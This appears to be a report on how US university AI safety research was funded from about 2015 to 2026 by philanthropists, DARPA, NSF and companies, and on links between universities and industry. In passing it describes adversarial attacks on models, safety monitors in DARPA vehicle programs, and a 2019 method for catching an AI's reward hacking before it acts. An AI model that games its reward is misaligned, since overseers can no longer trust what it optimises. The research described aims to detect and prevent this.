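Some of the program's rules made it harder to spend the money well. Musk's contribution had to go out in equal parts, $2 million a year for three years. Suppose the panel chose three-year projects costing $1.5 million a year and one-year projects costing $500,000. The first year would use the full $2 million, but the second and third would each leave $500,000 unspent. Open Philanthropy's money did not have this restriction. One of its staff, Howie Lempel, also helped redesign budgets so that shorter projects could run longer. Open Philanthropy thought about ten projects would otherwise have lost some of their value.

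The institute also capped overhead at 15 percent. On $100,000 of research costs, a university that normally charged 57.5 percent would collect $15,000 instead of $57,500. Some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate the lower rate with their university. The institute told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets and long applications had put off some strong applicants at leading institutions, and that this partly explained why few of the winning projects used deep learning. If so, the rules reduced funding for work on deep learning, which produced the most important AI systems of the next decade.

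Open Philanthropy considered the round valuable even though it might produce little useful research. The round was the first call for proposals that explicitly offered mainstream academics money for AI safety, and Open Philanthropy wanted them to feel that applying had been worth their time. Open Philanthropy worried that more attention to AI safety might lead to counterproductive regulation, but expected such work to reduce that risk on balance.

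The 2018 round distributed $2 million of Musk's original pledge among ten projects. Slightly more than half went to people at US universities:

- Allan Dafoe, Yale: $276,000 for a program on AI governance
- Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford: $250,000
- Peter Stone, UT Austin: $200,000
- Josh Tenenbaum, MIT: $150,000
- Stefano Ermon, Stanford: $100,000
- James Miller, Smith College: $78,289 for a guide to utility functions for AGI theorists

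The average of about $176,000 for up to three years could support one student, but not a research group.

### Why pay for a center?

Open Philanthropy funded CHAI in 2016 to pay for Russell's research and, it hoped, to help establish AI safety as an academic field. It expected the center to give curious researchers somewhere to learn about the subject and to let those already committed spend more time on it. It also thought that a well-funded center at a major university would help the work gain acceptance as part of machine learning.

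This strategy came partly from Open Philanthropy's unfinished study of how philanthropists had built other fields. The study suggested that successful efforts very often included new academic centers. That is only modest evidence that centers cause success, because unsuccessful efforts may have included them just as often. The case for this center was stronger, because Russell did not plan to announce it without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide that money soon.

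The grant was still much smaller than the budget Russell had in mind. He estimated that the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant provided an average of $1.1 million a year. The 2021 renewal, at its current size, provides about $2.4 million a year, roughly a third of Russell's eventual figure.

### The 50 percent forecast

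Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast with the 2016 grant so that it could later check its judgment. It gave a 50 percent chance that, two years later, the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors considered reasonably good.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the result. The condition about reputation was probably met, since the center was publishing at selective conferences and Open Philanthropy later more than doubled its annual support. The condition about spending is more doubtful. Russell's other main sources of money in 2016 were:

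- The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation: $1.5 million over ten years, or $150,000 a year
- The Future of Life Institute: about $340,000, or roughly $113,000 a year if he spread it over three years
- A US defense research agency: about $280,000

Even if Russell had spent all of the defense money in a single year, these sources and the launch grant would have provided only about $1.65 million that year. The center could have reached $2 million by spending the launch grant faster than planned, finding new donors, or counting its other professors' grants. Without evidence that it did, the forecast was probably wrong.

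When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it saw only an even chance of success, and it could reasonably think a center was worth its cost of $1.5 million a year. A failure would therefore not mean that the grant was a mistake.

### What Liang's grant bought

Percy Liang's main grant was $1,337,600 over four years, or $334,400 a year. It would pay for about three graduate students and about 20 percent of Liang's research time at Stanford. At the illustrative cost used earlier, $83,000 a year for each student, the students would cost $249,000 a year, leaving about $85,000 for Liang's time, computers, travel and the overhead on them. Over four years, the grant would pay for about 12 years of student work, or about two complete PhDs.

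The money for Levine and Dragan seems to have paid for somewhat more per dollar. It came to $362,504 a year and supported four students and about 20 percent of each professor's time, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017). Open Philanthropy gave the money as two gifts, and universities often take less overhead from gifts than from grants. This may explain some of the difference, though students at Stanford and Berkeley also cost different amounts.

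Before the main grant, Open Philanthropy paid Liang $25,000 so that he could spend substantial time discussing his plans with its staff. Two of its technical advisors then reviewed the proposal. They disagreed with Liang and with each other about the likely value of some parts, but both recommended the grant. Open Philanthropy planned a detailed conversation with Liang every six months and shorter ones about once a month, rather than settling these disagreements in advance.

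These conversations and the prospect of a renewal gave Open Philanthropy some influence over the research. It planned to have its advisors judge the results and the next proposal, and to look at how well the project had brought students into the field. It thought the most likely reason for ending its support would be that Liang or his students decided alignment didn't suit them. Good Ventures records that Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1.5 million over three years, about 50 percent more per year than before.

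### The fellowship for PhD students

From 2018, Open Philanthropy also supported PhD students directly. It thought transformative AI would probably be good for people but carried significant risks, so it wanted promising researchers to think about its effects early in their careers.

The first class had seven students, chosen from more than 180 applicants (Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, 2018). The third had more than 380 applicants for ten places (Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*, 2020). The other figures below come from the pages for the *2019 Class* (2019), *2021 Class* (2021) and *2022 Class* (2022).

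| Class | Students | Estimated total over five years | Average per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The totals are estimates because tuition and exchange rates change. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) lists an estimated total of $1,135,000 for the first class. Not all of the money went to US universities. Four of the seven students in the 2018 class studied in the United States, as did eight of the ten in the 2020 class, four of them at Stanford.

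Fellows did not have to study AI safety. Open Philanthropy wanted fellows who were interested in making AI's long-term effects central to their research, but left them to work out which research would help most. Aditi Raghunathan and Dan Hendrycks already worked on reliability, but Noam Brown had built a program that beat top poker players, and Cody Coleman worked on making machine learning cheaper. Open Philanthropy also planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year, hoping they would form a community.

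It is hard to say how many researchers the fellowship added to the field. Nearly all the students strong enough to win a place would have found other funding for a PhD. The fellowship probably had more effect on what they worked on, because it made them less dependent on their supervisors' grants. At least two of the 2020 fellows, Hendrycks and Peter Henderson, made safety a large part of their later careers.

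### Support from outside the university

Some of the money for university research went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that provides services to university groups, including CHAI, rather than to the universities themselves. BERI can hire people and buy equipment for a professor, which is probably quicker than going through the university.

Open Philanthropy began funding BERI's work with CHAI in 2017. In November 2019 it gave BERI another $705,000 over two years, part of which paid for machine learning researchers BERI had hired (Longterm Wiki, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*). A further $150,000 in January 2020 was meant to help BERI find other groups to work with (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — General Support*, 2020). Later, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,126,160 to set up a computer cluster for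 CHAI and hire a part-time administrator for it, slightly more than CHAI's original grant provided in an average year.

SFF mostly supported independent organizations. In its late 2019 round, six "recommenders" used a spreadsheet to estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organization. For example, if a recommender thought a lab badly needed $50,000 to keep a researcher but had little use for more, the estimate would start high and drop sharply after $50,000. The donors decided how much weight to give each recommender, and the spreadsheet simulated what would happen if the donors delegated their money in different ways.

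The method favors an organization that one recommender is enthusiastic about over one that everybody mildly approves of, so it could help an unusual academic project that a committee would reject. Any recommender can still veto a public endorsement. However, only one US university laboratory was among the late 2019 recommendations, and it received $20,000 of about $2 million.

SFF's support for university work grew after that. In early 2021 Tallinn gave $333,000 for a collaboration between BERI and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*. By June 2022, CHAI had received nearly $780,000 from SFF.

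### Did one donor shape the field?

Open Philanthropy provided more than three quarters of the money in the first table, even assuming that all of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 money, apart from the Oxford center's, went to US universities. CHAI depended on Open Philanthropy even more. According to the EA Forum, the center received roughly $18 million from its three main philanthropic donors up to June 2022, about 95 percent of it from Open Philanthropy.

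A donor that large can influence a field without telling anyone what to study. Professors may propose what they expect the donor to like, and students tend to go where there are paid positions. Topics the donor undervalues then attract few researchers, and there may be no other donor large enough to correct the mistake.

Open Philanthropy had described a version of this problem in 2015. While it was deciding how much to add to the first round, the Future of Life Institute was helping it judge the proposals and also asking it for money. The institute therefore had a reason to make the whole set look good, which conflicted with its reason, as a partner, to point out weak proposals. Open Philanthropy thought the institute had not always pointed out problems, and found fewer very strong proposals than it had been led to expect. Professors who hope to have their grants renewed have a similar reason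 to sound optimistic.

Open Philanthropy considered researchers' values as well as their ability. It was "highly confident" that Liang shared its interests and values. In 2018 it spent about $159,000 on scholarships for two early-career researchers, as part of an effort to support people who were "value-aligned and qualified". A donor that wants to reduce a particular risk has good reason to choose people who care about it, but this can also exclude researchers who would question the donor's understanding of the risk.

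The people who judged grants sometimes came from the groups that received them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) shows that Andrew Critch of CHAI was one of SFF's recommenders in late 2019 and early 2020. Adam Gleave, a PhD student at CHAI, became a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, another effective altruism funder, in September 2020. According to its *September 2020* (2020), the fund wanted more people with a background in AI safety research to assess applications. In a field this small, most of the people qualified to judge a proposal probably knew the applicants. The overlap isn't evidence of favoritism, but it made the smaller funders a less independent check on Open Philanthropy than they might appear.

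Open Philanthropy left researchers free to choose their topics. Liang could pick from a broad list, Levine and Dragan could change direction during the grant, and the fellows could work on almost anything. This freedom is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy dictated research, but a less convincing one to the charge that it chose the researchers, since a donor that picks people who agree with it has less need to instruct them.

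A better defense is that Open Philanthropy mostly paid Liang, Madry and Kolter to continue in directions they had already chosen. Liang's 2015 project for the Future of Life Institute was about detecting failures and robustness, two years before his large grant from Open Philanthropy. Madry and Kolter had published their best-known work on adversarial examples before they received the robustness grants. This makes it less likely that the donor invented the agenda, but it also raises the question of how much of the research would have happened without the grants. Government and company money was also available for robustness.

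CHAI is the clearest case of a funder having strong influence. Russell's ideas were his own, but without Open Philanthropy's funding he would probably have pursued them with a few students instead of building a center. At the center, students who might otherwise have worked on something else learned his approach.

Open Philanthropy could also point out that it had not displaced other donors. In 2015 researchers had asked for about 14 times as much as the first round could provide, and in 2016 it knew of no other donor likely to give CHAI substantial support. It had also welcomed a wide range of approaches, because it thought nobody could yet tell which would matter. The field was almost certainly better off with one large donor than with none, but the lack of alternatives also meant that the donor's mistakes would have done the field considerable harm.

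### The donors in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy is now Coefficient Giving, and the Longterm Wiki files its AI grants under the program name "Navigating Transformative AI". It continued to support university research, but its newer grants at Stanford have more specific purposes than Liang's first one. In 2025 its list of grants included:

- $2,937,000 for a test of how well language model agents can carry out cybersecurity tasks
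- $880,000 over two years for a test of how well such agents can generate research ideas
- $120,000 for a workshop on the economic and social effects of transformative AI

The cybersecurity grant alone is more than twice the size of Liang's 2017 grant. Knowing what current models can do is more urgent than it was in 2017, and it is much easier for a donor to check whether a professor has built a test than whether an open-ended agenda has reduced a distant risk. Professors with less predictable ideas may find this kind of funding harder to get. Open Philanthropy still makes academic grants for alignment, including one of its smaller ones, $153,820 to Stanford for research by Clark Barrett and a student, Scott Viteri.

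The fellowship seems to have ended with the 2022 class. CHAI's five-year renewal was due to run until about the beginning of 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) still makes some grants to US universities, including $170,000 in 2025 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell. Its largest recent offer is aimed at companies. SFF describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million, from the related Survival and Flourishing Corp, for starting a system in which leading AI labs inspect each other for security risks before releasing their models.

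## How much came from government and companies?

US government agencies probably gave universities more money for safe and reliable AI than philanthropists did, though very little of it was for research on the risks of advanced AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays universities and companies to develop technology for the US military, ran the largest programs. Companies paid smaller sums through membership schemes and awards to individual professors, but a large share of computer science professors received some company money.

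### Russell's money before CHAI

Before his center opened in 2016, Stuart Russell had about $2.1 million from the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and DARPA. Only DARPA's part, about 13 percent, came from the US government. According to Open Philanthropy, he had already committed most of this money or soon would.

A single paper could draw on several of these sources. In the paper that introduced assistance games, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thanked DARPA, the Future of Life Institute, and Berkeley DeepDrive, a center for research on self-driving cars that has company sponsors. The DARPA program they named was about scientific discovery, not AI safety. A professor with a broad enough grant could spend some of it on a subject the funder hadn't asked for.

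Russell had also applied for an "Expedition" award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science. It would have provided roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy knew these awards were highly competitive and decided on its own grant without waiting for the result.

The bid seems to have failed. When NSF announced the winners in March 2018, Berkeley's award went to Ion Stoica's RISELab, which worked on software for making fast and secure decisions from live data. Winning would have added $700,000 to $1 million a year to the launch grant and Russell's other long-term money, bringing the center to about $2 million a year, the level in Open Philanthropy's 50 percent forecast.

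### DARPA's three programs

The budgets in this table come from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019). They cover whole programs, including the companies and government laboratories that took part, and the 2020 figures are requested amounts.

| Program | Start | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020 | Universities included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | May 2017 | $17.4 million | $18.8 million | $26.1 million | Berkeley, Boston University, Massachusetts, Brown |
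| Assured Autonomy | Announced August 2017 | $15.7 million | $17.5 million | $25.6 million | Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Pennsylvania |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) | Announced February 2019 | – | – | – | Maryland, Georgia Tech, Johns Hopkins, MIT, Carnegie Mellon |

The first two programs total $121 million over three years, about five times the Open Philanthropy grants listed earlier. Universities received only part of that money. The contract database HigherGov lists up to $12.6 million from Assured Autonomy for HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, and up to $9.9 million for Vanderbilt University.

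Even so, $9.9 million over a little more than six years is about $1.6 million a year, which is more per year than CHAI got from Open Philanthropy's launch grant. HigherGov also lists 34 bids in the competition that Vanderbilt won.

### Assured Autonomy

DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy to find ways to guarantee the safety of vehicles that continue to learn. Engineers could already test and verify machines that did not learn and that worked in well-understood surroundings. The program was meant to extend this assurance to machines that used neural networks, both during design and in operation.

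The first phase lasted 18 months. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three demonstrations:

- In the air program, a Berkeley team worked with Boeing and two other companies on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The team built VerifAI, a toolkit for analyzing systems that contain machine learning, and a monitor that watched for abnormal inputs. When the monitor detected an obstacle, the aircraft went around it. When something obscured the camera, the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely.
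- On land, HRL Laboratories worked with the Army on a small military vehicle. The company searched for situations in which a neural network would be unsafe, confirmed them in simulation, and then had the vehicle follow a path around real obstacles.
- Under water, Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on a vehicle that inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map. It combined what would normally have been several missions into one.

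This was closer to real use than most of the university research described so far, which used simulations or collections of photographs. But DARPA was describing its own program and gave no figures for missed obstacles or false alarms. The program's manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

Unlike a proof about a single network, the runway monitor can also respond to a failure nobody predicted. But it depends on having a safe response available. An aircraft can stop on the ground but not in the air, and a system that gives advice or trades shares may have no equivalent of stopping.

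### Defending models against deception

GARD was about adversarial examples, such as Dawn Song's altered stop sign. DARPA (2019) wanted defenses that did not depend on knowing the attack in advance, as did Aleksander Madry and the groups working on certificates.

DARPA awarded a team at the University of Maryland about $3.1 million. According to *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, an article from the university's computing institute, UMIACS, the researchers planned to build defenses that worked in practice, prove that certain attacks could not get past them, and improve the theory of why models are vulnerable. They had in mind systems such as copyright filters and fake news detectors.

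The Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, where Dan Hendrycks had begun his work on unfamiliar inputs, received almost the same amount, according to HigherGov. Intel led another team with Georgia Tech. Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine learning spoofing* reported in April 2020 that 15 other organizations would take part, including Johns Hopkins, MIT and Carnegie Mellon.

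DARPA released the money in stages. HigherGov shows that Maryland's agreement began in December 2019 with $186,000 and an end date one year later. Extensions moved the end date to May 2024 and raised the total to $3,077,884. Percy Liang, by contrast, knew in 2017 that he had four years of support from Open Philanthropy. A professor who hires a PhD student on a one-year funding commitment takes a risk that a longer grant would largely remove.

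The timing also means GARD paid for little of the robustness research published before the end of 2020. Earlier work relied more on NSF and companies. For example, Madry and his co-authors thanked NSF and Google for supporting their 2017 paper on adversarial training.

### Explainable AI

The third program is harder to classify. It was meant to help people understand the decisions of AI systems, so that an intelligence analyst or a military vehicle operator would know when to rely on them. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes 11 teams that built systems and another that studied the psychology of explanation.

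The teams had three basic strategies: change a neural network so that it learned features people can recognize, use a simpler model that people can read directly, or treat the model as a sealed box and experiment on it from outside. A team led by the company Charles River Analytics, with researchers from Massachusetts and Brown, experimented by adding or removing concepts a person would recognize and recording how the system's output changed. Daigle (2017), in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*, put that team's contract at close to $8 million.

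The Berkeley team's plans covered driving, the strategy game StarCraft II and answering questions about pictures. The team distinguished between generating explanations and choosing one. To choose, the system would use a model of what the listener already believed, similar to how CHAI's robots modeled the person they were helping.

DARPA wanted the teams to test explanations on people. Participants would do a task with full explanations, partial ones, none, or a standard system that could not explain itself. The experimenters would measure how well participants did, whether they could predict the system's behavior, and whether they trusted it appropriately. An explanation that only raises trust could make an accident more likely. If a system is right 70 percent of the time and people accept all of its advice, a good explanation should make them accept less of it, provided they learn to spot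 the bad 30 percent.

Explainable AI belongs in the total if AI safety includes helping people notice a system's mistakes. The Assured Autonomy budget alone was $59 million for the three years, more than twice the Open Philanthropy grants.

### What DARPA wanted in return

All three programs were small parts of DARPA's spending on AI. Highnam (2021), then the agency's acting director, put its "AI Next" campaign at $2 billion over five years, or $400 million a year on average. The 2020 requests for Assured Autonomy and Explainable AI together came to about an eighth of that annual average. In July 2020 Highnam told reporters that there was "a major issue with the robustness of these technologies", and the agency was seeking more money to address it, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA Eyes More 2022 Funds To Improve AI Reliability* (2020).

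The agency wanted reliability so that the military could use AI more. Its budget documents list faster and more efficient deployment of autonomous systems as a goal of Assured Autonomy. People who worry mainly about accidents can welcome this, because tested vehicles are safer than untested ones, but those who think armed forces should adopt autonomous systems slowly may see the research as removing a useful obstacle. None of the three programs was about machines that resist human control, so a professor who wanted to study that would have had to fit it into a project on vehicles, attacks or explanations.

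### NSF and the mixed funding of one tool

NSF money is harder to add up because it came in many separate awards to professors and students, under headings such as security, robotics and software verification. For example, Dylan Hadfield-Menell had an NSF graduate fellowship while he worked on assistance games at Berkeley, although NSF had no program for that work.

A single tool could have many funders. The 2019 paper on Marabou, the Stanford group's successor to Reluplex, acknowledges support from DARPA, NSF and the Federal Aviation Administration, as well as Ford, Intel, Siemens and General Electric. Most of these organizations build, regulate or buy machines that can kill people when they malfunction, so they had reason to fund verification whether or not they worried about superintelligence.

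### Stanford's membership fees

The Stanford Center for AI Safety ran an industrial affiliates program, in which companies pay a university center an annual fee for access to its research, staff and students. The program had two levels. Associate Members paid $100,000 a year and received invitations to two annual research retreats, access to the center's Slack channel, seminar announcements and a book of student résumés. Core Members paid $300,000 a year and were expected to stay for at least three years. They could also help define a large research project, join the board of advisors, receive faculty visits and send an employee to Stanford as a visiting scholar.

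The brochure with these prices is undated, but it names Anthony Corso as executive director. Corso was still a doctoral student in 2020, so this edition was probably published between 2021 and about 2024, when a later one appeared. An old email link in the file goes to Steve Eglash, an earlier contact who ran industry programs in Stanford's computer science department. The brochure therefore updates an older one, and companies may well have paid the same fees in 2020, though this is an inference.

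Stanford required affiliates programs to keep research open, publish and share results broadly, and leave professors free to choose their topics and methods. A carmaker paying these fees could not have the center look for faults in its software and keep the results secret, or order a professor to stop studying a subject.

The rules could not prevent companies from influencing research in subtler ways. Core Members paid partly for a chance to help shape a project, and a professor who wanted a company to renew had a reason to choose problems that interested it. At the illustrative cost of $83,000 a year per student used earlier, one Core membership would pay for three and a half students. A group of that size could be unable to admit anyone new for a year if it lost a Core Member's funding.

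The center has since changed its prices:

| | Older brochure | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | $100,000 (Associate) | $50,000 (Supporter) |
| Middle level | – | $150,000 (Associate) |
| Highest level | $300,000 (Core) | $300,000 (Strategic) |
| Visiting scholar | Included for Core, extra for Associate | $75,000 extra for Associate and Strategic |

The fee for visiting scholars comes from the Stanford Center for AI Safety's Industry Affiliates Program. Members can now ask for additional money to support a particular research area or professor, but the program's director decides exactly where it goes.

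In February 2026 the Stanford Center for AI Safety listed two Core Members, Torc Robotics and Accenture, and one Associate Member, NRI. Their fees would total $700,000 or $750,000 a year, depending on which set of prices applied, about as much as Maryland's GARD award provided in an average year. None of the three develops the most advanced AI models. Torc makes self-driving trucks, which fits the center's long interest in vehicles.

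### BAIR Commons

Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR), the laboratory to which many of CHAI's professors and students belonged, started its Open Research Commons in 2019. The Commons attracted companies that were building the most advanced AI, and its members included Amazon, Facebook, Google and Samsung. Companies joined to work with students and professors on projects that both sides wanted to do, and the results were meant to be open. The Commons covered AI in general, so only the money for its safety projects counts as safety funding.

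### The Grey Hoodie survey

Company funding outside membership schemes is harder to see. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to find out how many professors had received company money of any kind. They searched the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for awards, grants and jobs from 14 "Big Tech" companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

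| Professors | Total | Direct funding from Big Tech | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Work on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Wrote at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages leave out the many professors whose funding was unknown. The true share in the first row could be anywhere from 29 percent, if none of the 118 professors with unknown funding had direct funding, to 73 percent, if all of them did. Leaving out Toronto makes little difference, since 60 of the 117 professors with known funding at the three US universities (51 percent) had received some. The 88 percent figure is less reliable than the others, because the numbers for the four universities don't add up to the published total.

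Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct company funding than AI professors in general, although Abdalla and Abdalla emphasize how common company funding was among them. The simplest explanation is that companies paid for AI research and some of the researchers also wrote about ethics.

The survey also counted a small award from ten years earlier the same as a large current grant, and it counted a summer internship as a financial tie. It did not measure how much money was involved or whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. The four departments were among the richest in the field, and the survey did not separate AI safety researchers from the rest.

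### Is tobacco a fair comparison?

Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies to tobacco companies, which spent more than $130 million on supposedly independent science. Much of the research was good, but the tobacco industry's lawyers refused proposals based on the view that smoking was dangerous and steered money towards other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. The tobacco companies could then point to the funding as proof of their good intentions.

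Early readers of the paper objected that peer review would catch biased work. Abdalla and Abdalla replied that medicine had peer review too, and nobody in public health thought it was enough protection against tobacco money. This is a good reply, because reviewers judge submitted papers and cannot see the questions that nobody was funded to ask. Google said its work with universities was "not driven by policy influence in any way". A former employee of its policy and public relations department disputed this and described using a professor's work to influence policy.

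The comparison has two serious weaknesses, which Abdalla and Abdalla partly acknowledge. Court cases exposed the tobacco industry's intentions, but no similar collection of documents exists for technology companies, and they do not claim that these companies set out to corrupt research. Cigarettes are also far more clearly harmful than most software. Abdalla and Abdalla chose the comparison partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction" that makes readers take conflicts of interest seriously. That may be effective, but it doesn't show that the two cases are alike.

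For AI safety, the comparison fits some subjects much better than others. A company that sells self-driving software loses money when cars using it crash, so it has good reason to want honest research on robustness, but less reason to pay for research that might show a profitable product should not exist. Russell's criticism of software that maximizes engagement is an example of the latter, since social media companies earned money from the behavior he objected to. Abdalla and Abdalla similarly would accept company money for many technical problems but want people who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent.

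### What each source favored

Funders differed more in the subjects they supported than in the amounts they gave. DARPA paid for work on vehicles, defenses against attackers and explanations for military users. NSF supported a wide range of technical work that reviewers in established fields considered good. The companies that joined Stanford's center mostly wanted reliable products. Philanthropists were almost alone in paying professors specifically because of what advanced AI might do.

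Three DARPA awards, to Vanderbilt, Maryland and the Toyota institute, totaled $16.1 million by the time they ended, nearly as much as the $17.7 million Open Philanthropy had committed to CHAI by early 2021. Government funding would probably be well ahead of philanthropy if the count also included Berkeley's and Pennsylvania's shares of Assured Autonomy, the university shares of the other two programs, and NSF's many smaller awards.

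If work on current systems will carry over to much more capable ones, public money had already made AI safety a fairly well-funded subject by 2020. Otherwise, little besides the philanthropic grants should count, and the field was still tiny.

### Public money in 2025 and 2026

The DARPA awards to Vanderbilt, Maryland and the Toyota institute all ended in 2024, but DARPA has continued to fund similar work. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program* lists Vanderbilt and Berkeley among the organizations developing ways to collect evidence that a system is correct and to estimate the risks of using it on a particular mission. ANSR combines neural networks with older AI methods based on explicit rules, which are easier to check.

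In 2023, NSF moved closer to the philanthropists' concerns by offering $20 million with Open Philanthropy for research on "Safe Learning-Enabled Systems". Open Philanthropy provided $5 million, so most of the money was public. Professors could now apply to a federal agency for money designated for AI safety, which Russell could not do in 2016.

The Stanford center still listed both DARPA and NSF as sponsors in February 2026, without amounts. But federal support has become less predictable. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half. Congress kept most of the money in the budget it passed in January 2026, but until then a professor deciding whether to admit a student for five years could not have known that it would.

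## How did university groups work with industry labs and independent research organisations?

University groups had students, could award degrees and were free to publish almost anything. Companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Google had the computers and engineers to build very large models. Non-profits such as MIRI could let a researcher spend years on a question that might never lead to a paper. Each kind of organisation lacked something that another had, so around 2020 researchers often moved between them or worked for two at once.

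### Three students who left Berkeley

Rohin Shah went from CHAI to DeepMind, where he became a research scientist.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the first papers about assistance games, accepted a professorship at MIT starting in fall 2021 and planned to work as a research scientist at Facebook for the year before that. As far as Russell knew, no major university had previously hired a professor whose job talk (a candidate's lecture to the department) focused on the risks of misaligned AI.

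Jaime Fisac spent a year as a research scientist at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, before starting at Princeton in 2020. He studied how robots can learn and move among people without breaking safety limits, and Waymo had cars doing this on public roads.

For Hadfield-Menell and Fisac, then, a company job was meant to be a stop on the way to a professorship. This was unusual: *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that about 70 percent of new PhDs in AI go straight to companies. But Russell chose these graduates as examples of the center's success, so they are a poor guide to where its students usually went.

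A professor can train PhD students for decades, and each of them may later train others. Shah gave up that chance, but he could have a different kind of influence by working alongside people who were building some of the most capable systems in the world.

### Professors with two jobs

Some professors also worked at companies or outside research labs. Pieter Abbeel, one of CHAI's founding professors, also worked at OpenAI, and "The Off-Switch Game" lists both of his affiliations. In 2017 he co-founded Covariant, which made software for warehouse robots. Sergey Levine was a Berkeley professor who also did research at Google, Anca Dragan worked part-time for Waymo, and Zico Kolter was a chief scientist at Bosch's AI center while he led his group at Carnegie Mellon.

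A joint post at a university and a company could give a professor's students access to equipment, data and jobs, but it also gave the professor two employers with different interests. Kolter's work on robustness was useful both to Bosch, which makes car parts, and to other researchers, so there was no obvious conflict. A professor whose results suggested that an employer's product was dangerous would have been in a much more awkward position.

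In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities who had taken a company job or founded a startup between 2004 and 2018. They found 211, of whom 141 had left their universities completely and 70 had kept a post. The number moving each year rose from one in 2004 to 40 in both 2017 and 2018. Google and DeepMind together hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Carnegie Mellon, the University of Washington and Berkeley lost the most professors.

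The true numbers were probably higher, because at the four universities Gofman and Jin checked, the LinkedIn sample covered an average of only 71 percent of AI professors. Later departures also included more influential researchers. Between 2005 and 2011, the professors who left in a given year accounted for around 5 percent of the citations to AI professors at their universities, but by 2018 that share had risen to almost 19 percent.

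Gofman and Jin also found that when a university lost tenured AI professors, fewer of the students who graduated four to six years later founded AI startups, and their startups raised less early funding. The universities did not seem to attract weaker PhD students, and Gofman and Jin favour the explanation that students learned less about AI because the experts had gone. If so, students who wanted to work on safety probably suffered too. The average university in the data had only seven AI professors, so one departure could easily remove the only suitable supervisor.

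### Papers written together

After "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", university and company researchers continued to write papers together. At least two CHAI papers from 2019 and 2020 had co-authors at DeepMind.

One of them, "Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior" (2019), by Siddharth Reddy, Dragan, Levine and colleagues, dealt with the problem that a robot learning by trial and error may have to do something dangerous before a person can tell it not to. The researchers had a program learn a model of its surroundings and use it to generate hypothetical behavior, which a person then rated. Some of this was behavior the program was most uncertain about. The rest included behavior it currently scored highest, so that the person could catch reward hacking before it happened. The program acted only after it had learned from the ratings. The researchers tested this in a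 navigation task and a racing game, but with simulated people.

The other, "Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" (2020), by Adam Gleave and colleagues, gave researchers a way to check a learned goal. Two sets of rewards can look very different and still lead to the same best behavior, for example if every number in one is twice the number in the other. The method first removes differences of this sort. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards and turns it into a distance:

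distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Identical goals have a distance of 0 and opposite goals a distance of 1. A correlation of 0.92 gives a distance of √0.04 = 0.2. Researchers can use this distance to compare goals without training a robot to pursue each one. But they need to know the true goal, so the method is mainly useful for testing reward learning in experiments where someone has written that goal down.

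"Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries" (2019), a collaboration with OpenAI by Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues, studied attacks that a network's designers had not prepared for, such as artificial fog or snow. It compared each network's accuracy under an attack with that of networks trained against that attack. If networks trained on fog classify 60 percent of foggy images correctly, and a network trained only against tiny pixel changes classifies 30 percent correctly, the second network scores 50 out of 100. The comparison needed a lot of computing, because the researchers had to train separate networks for each kind and strength of attack.

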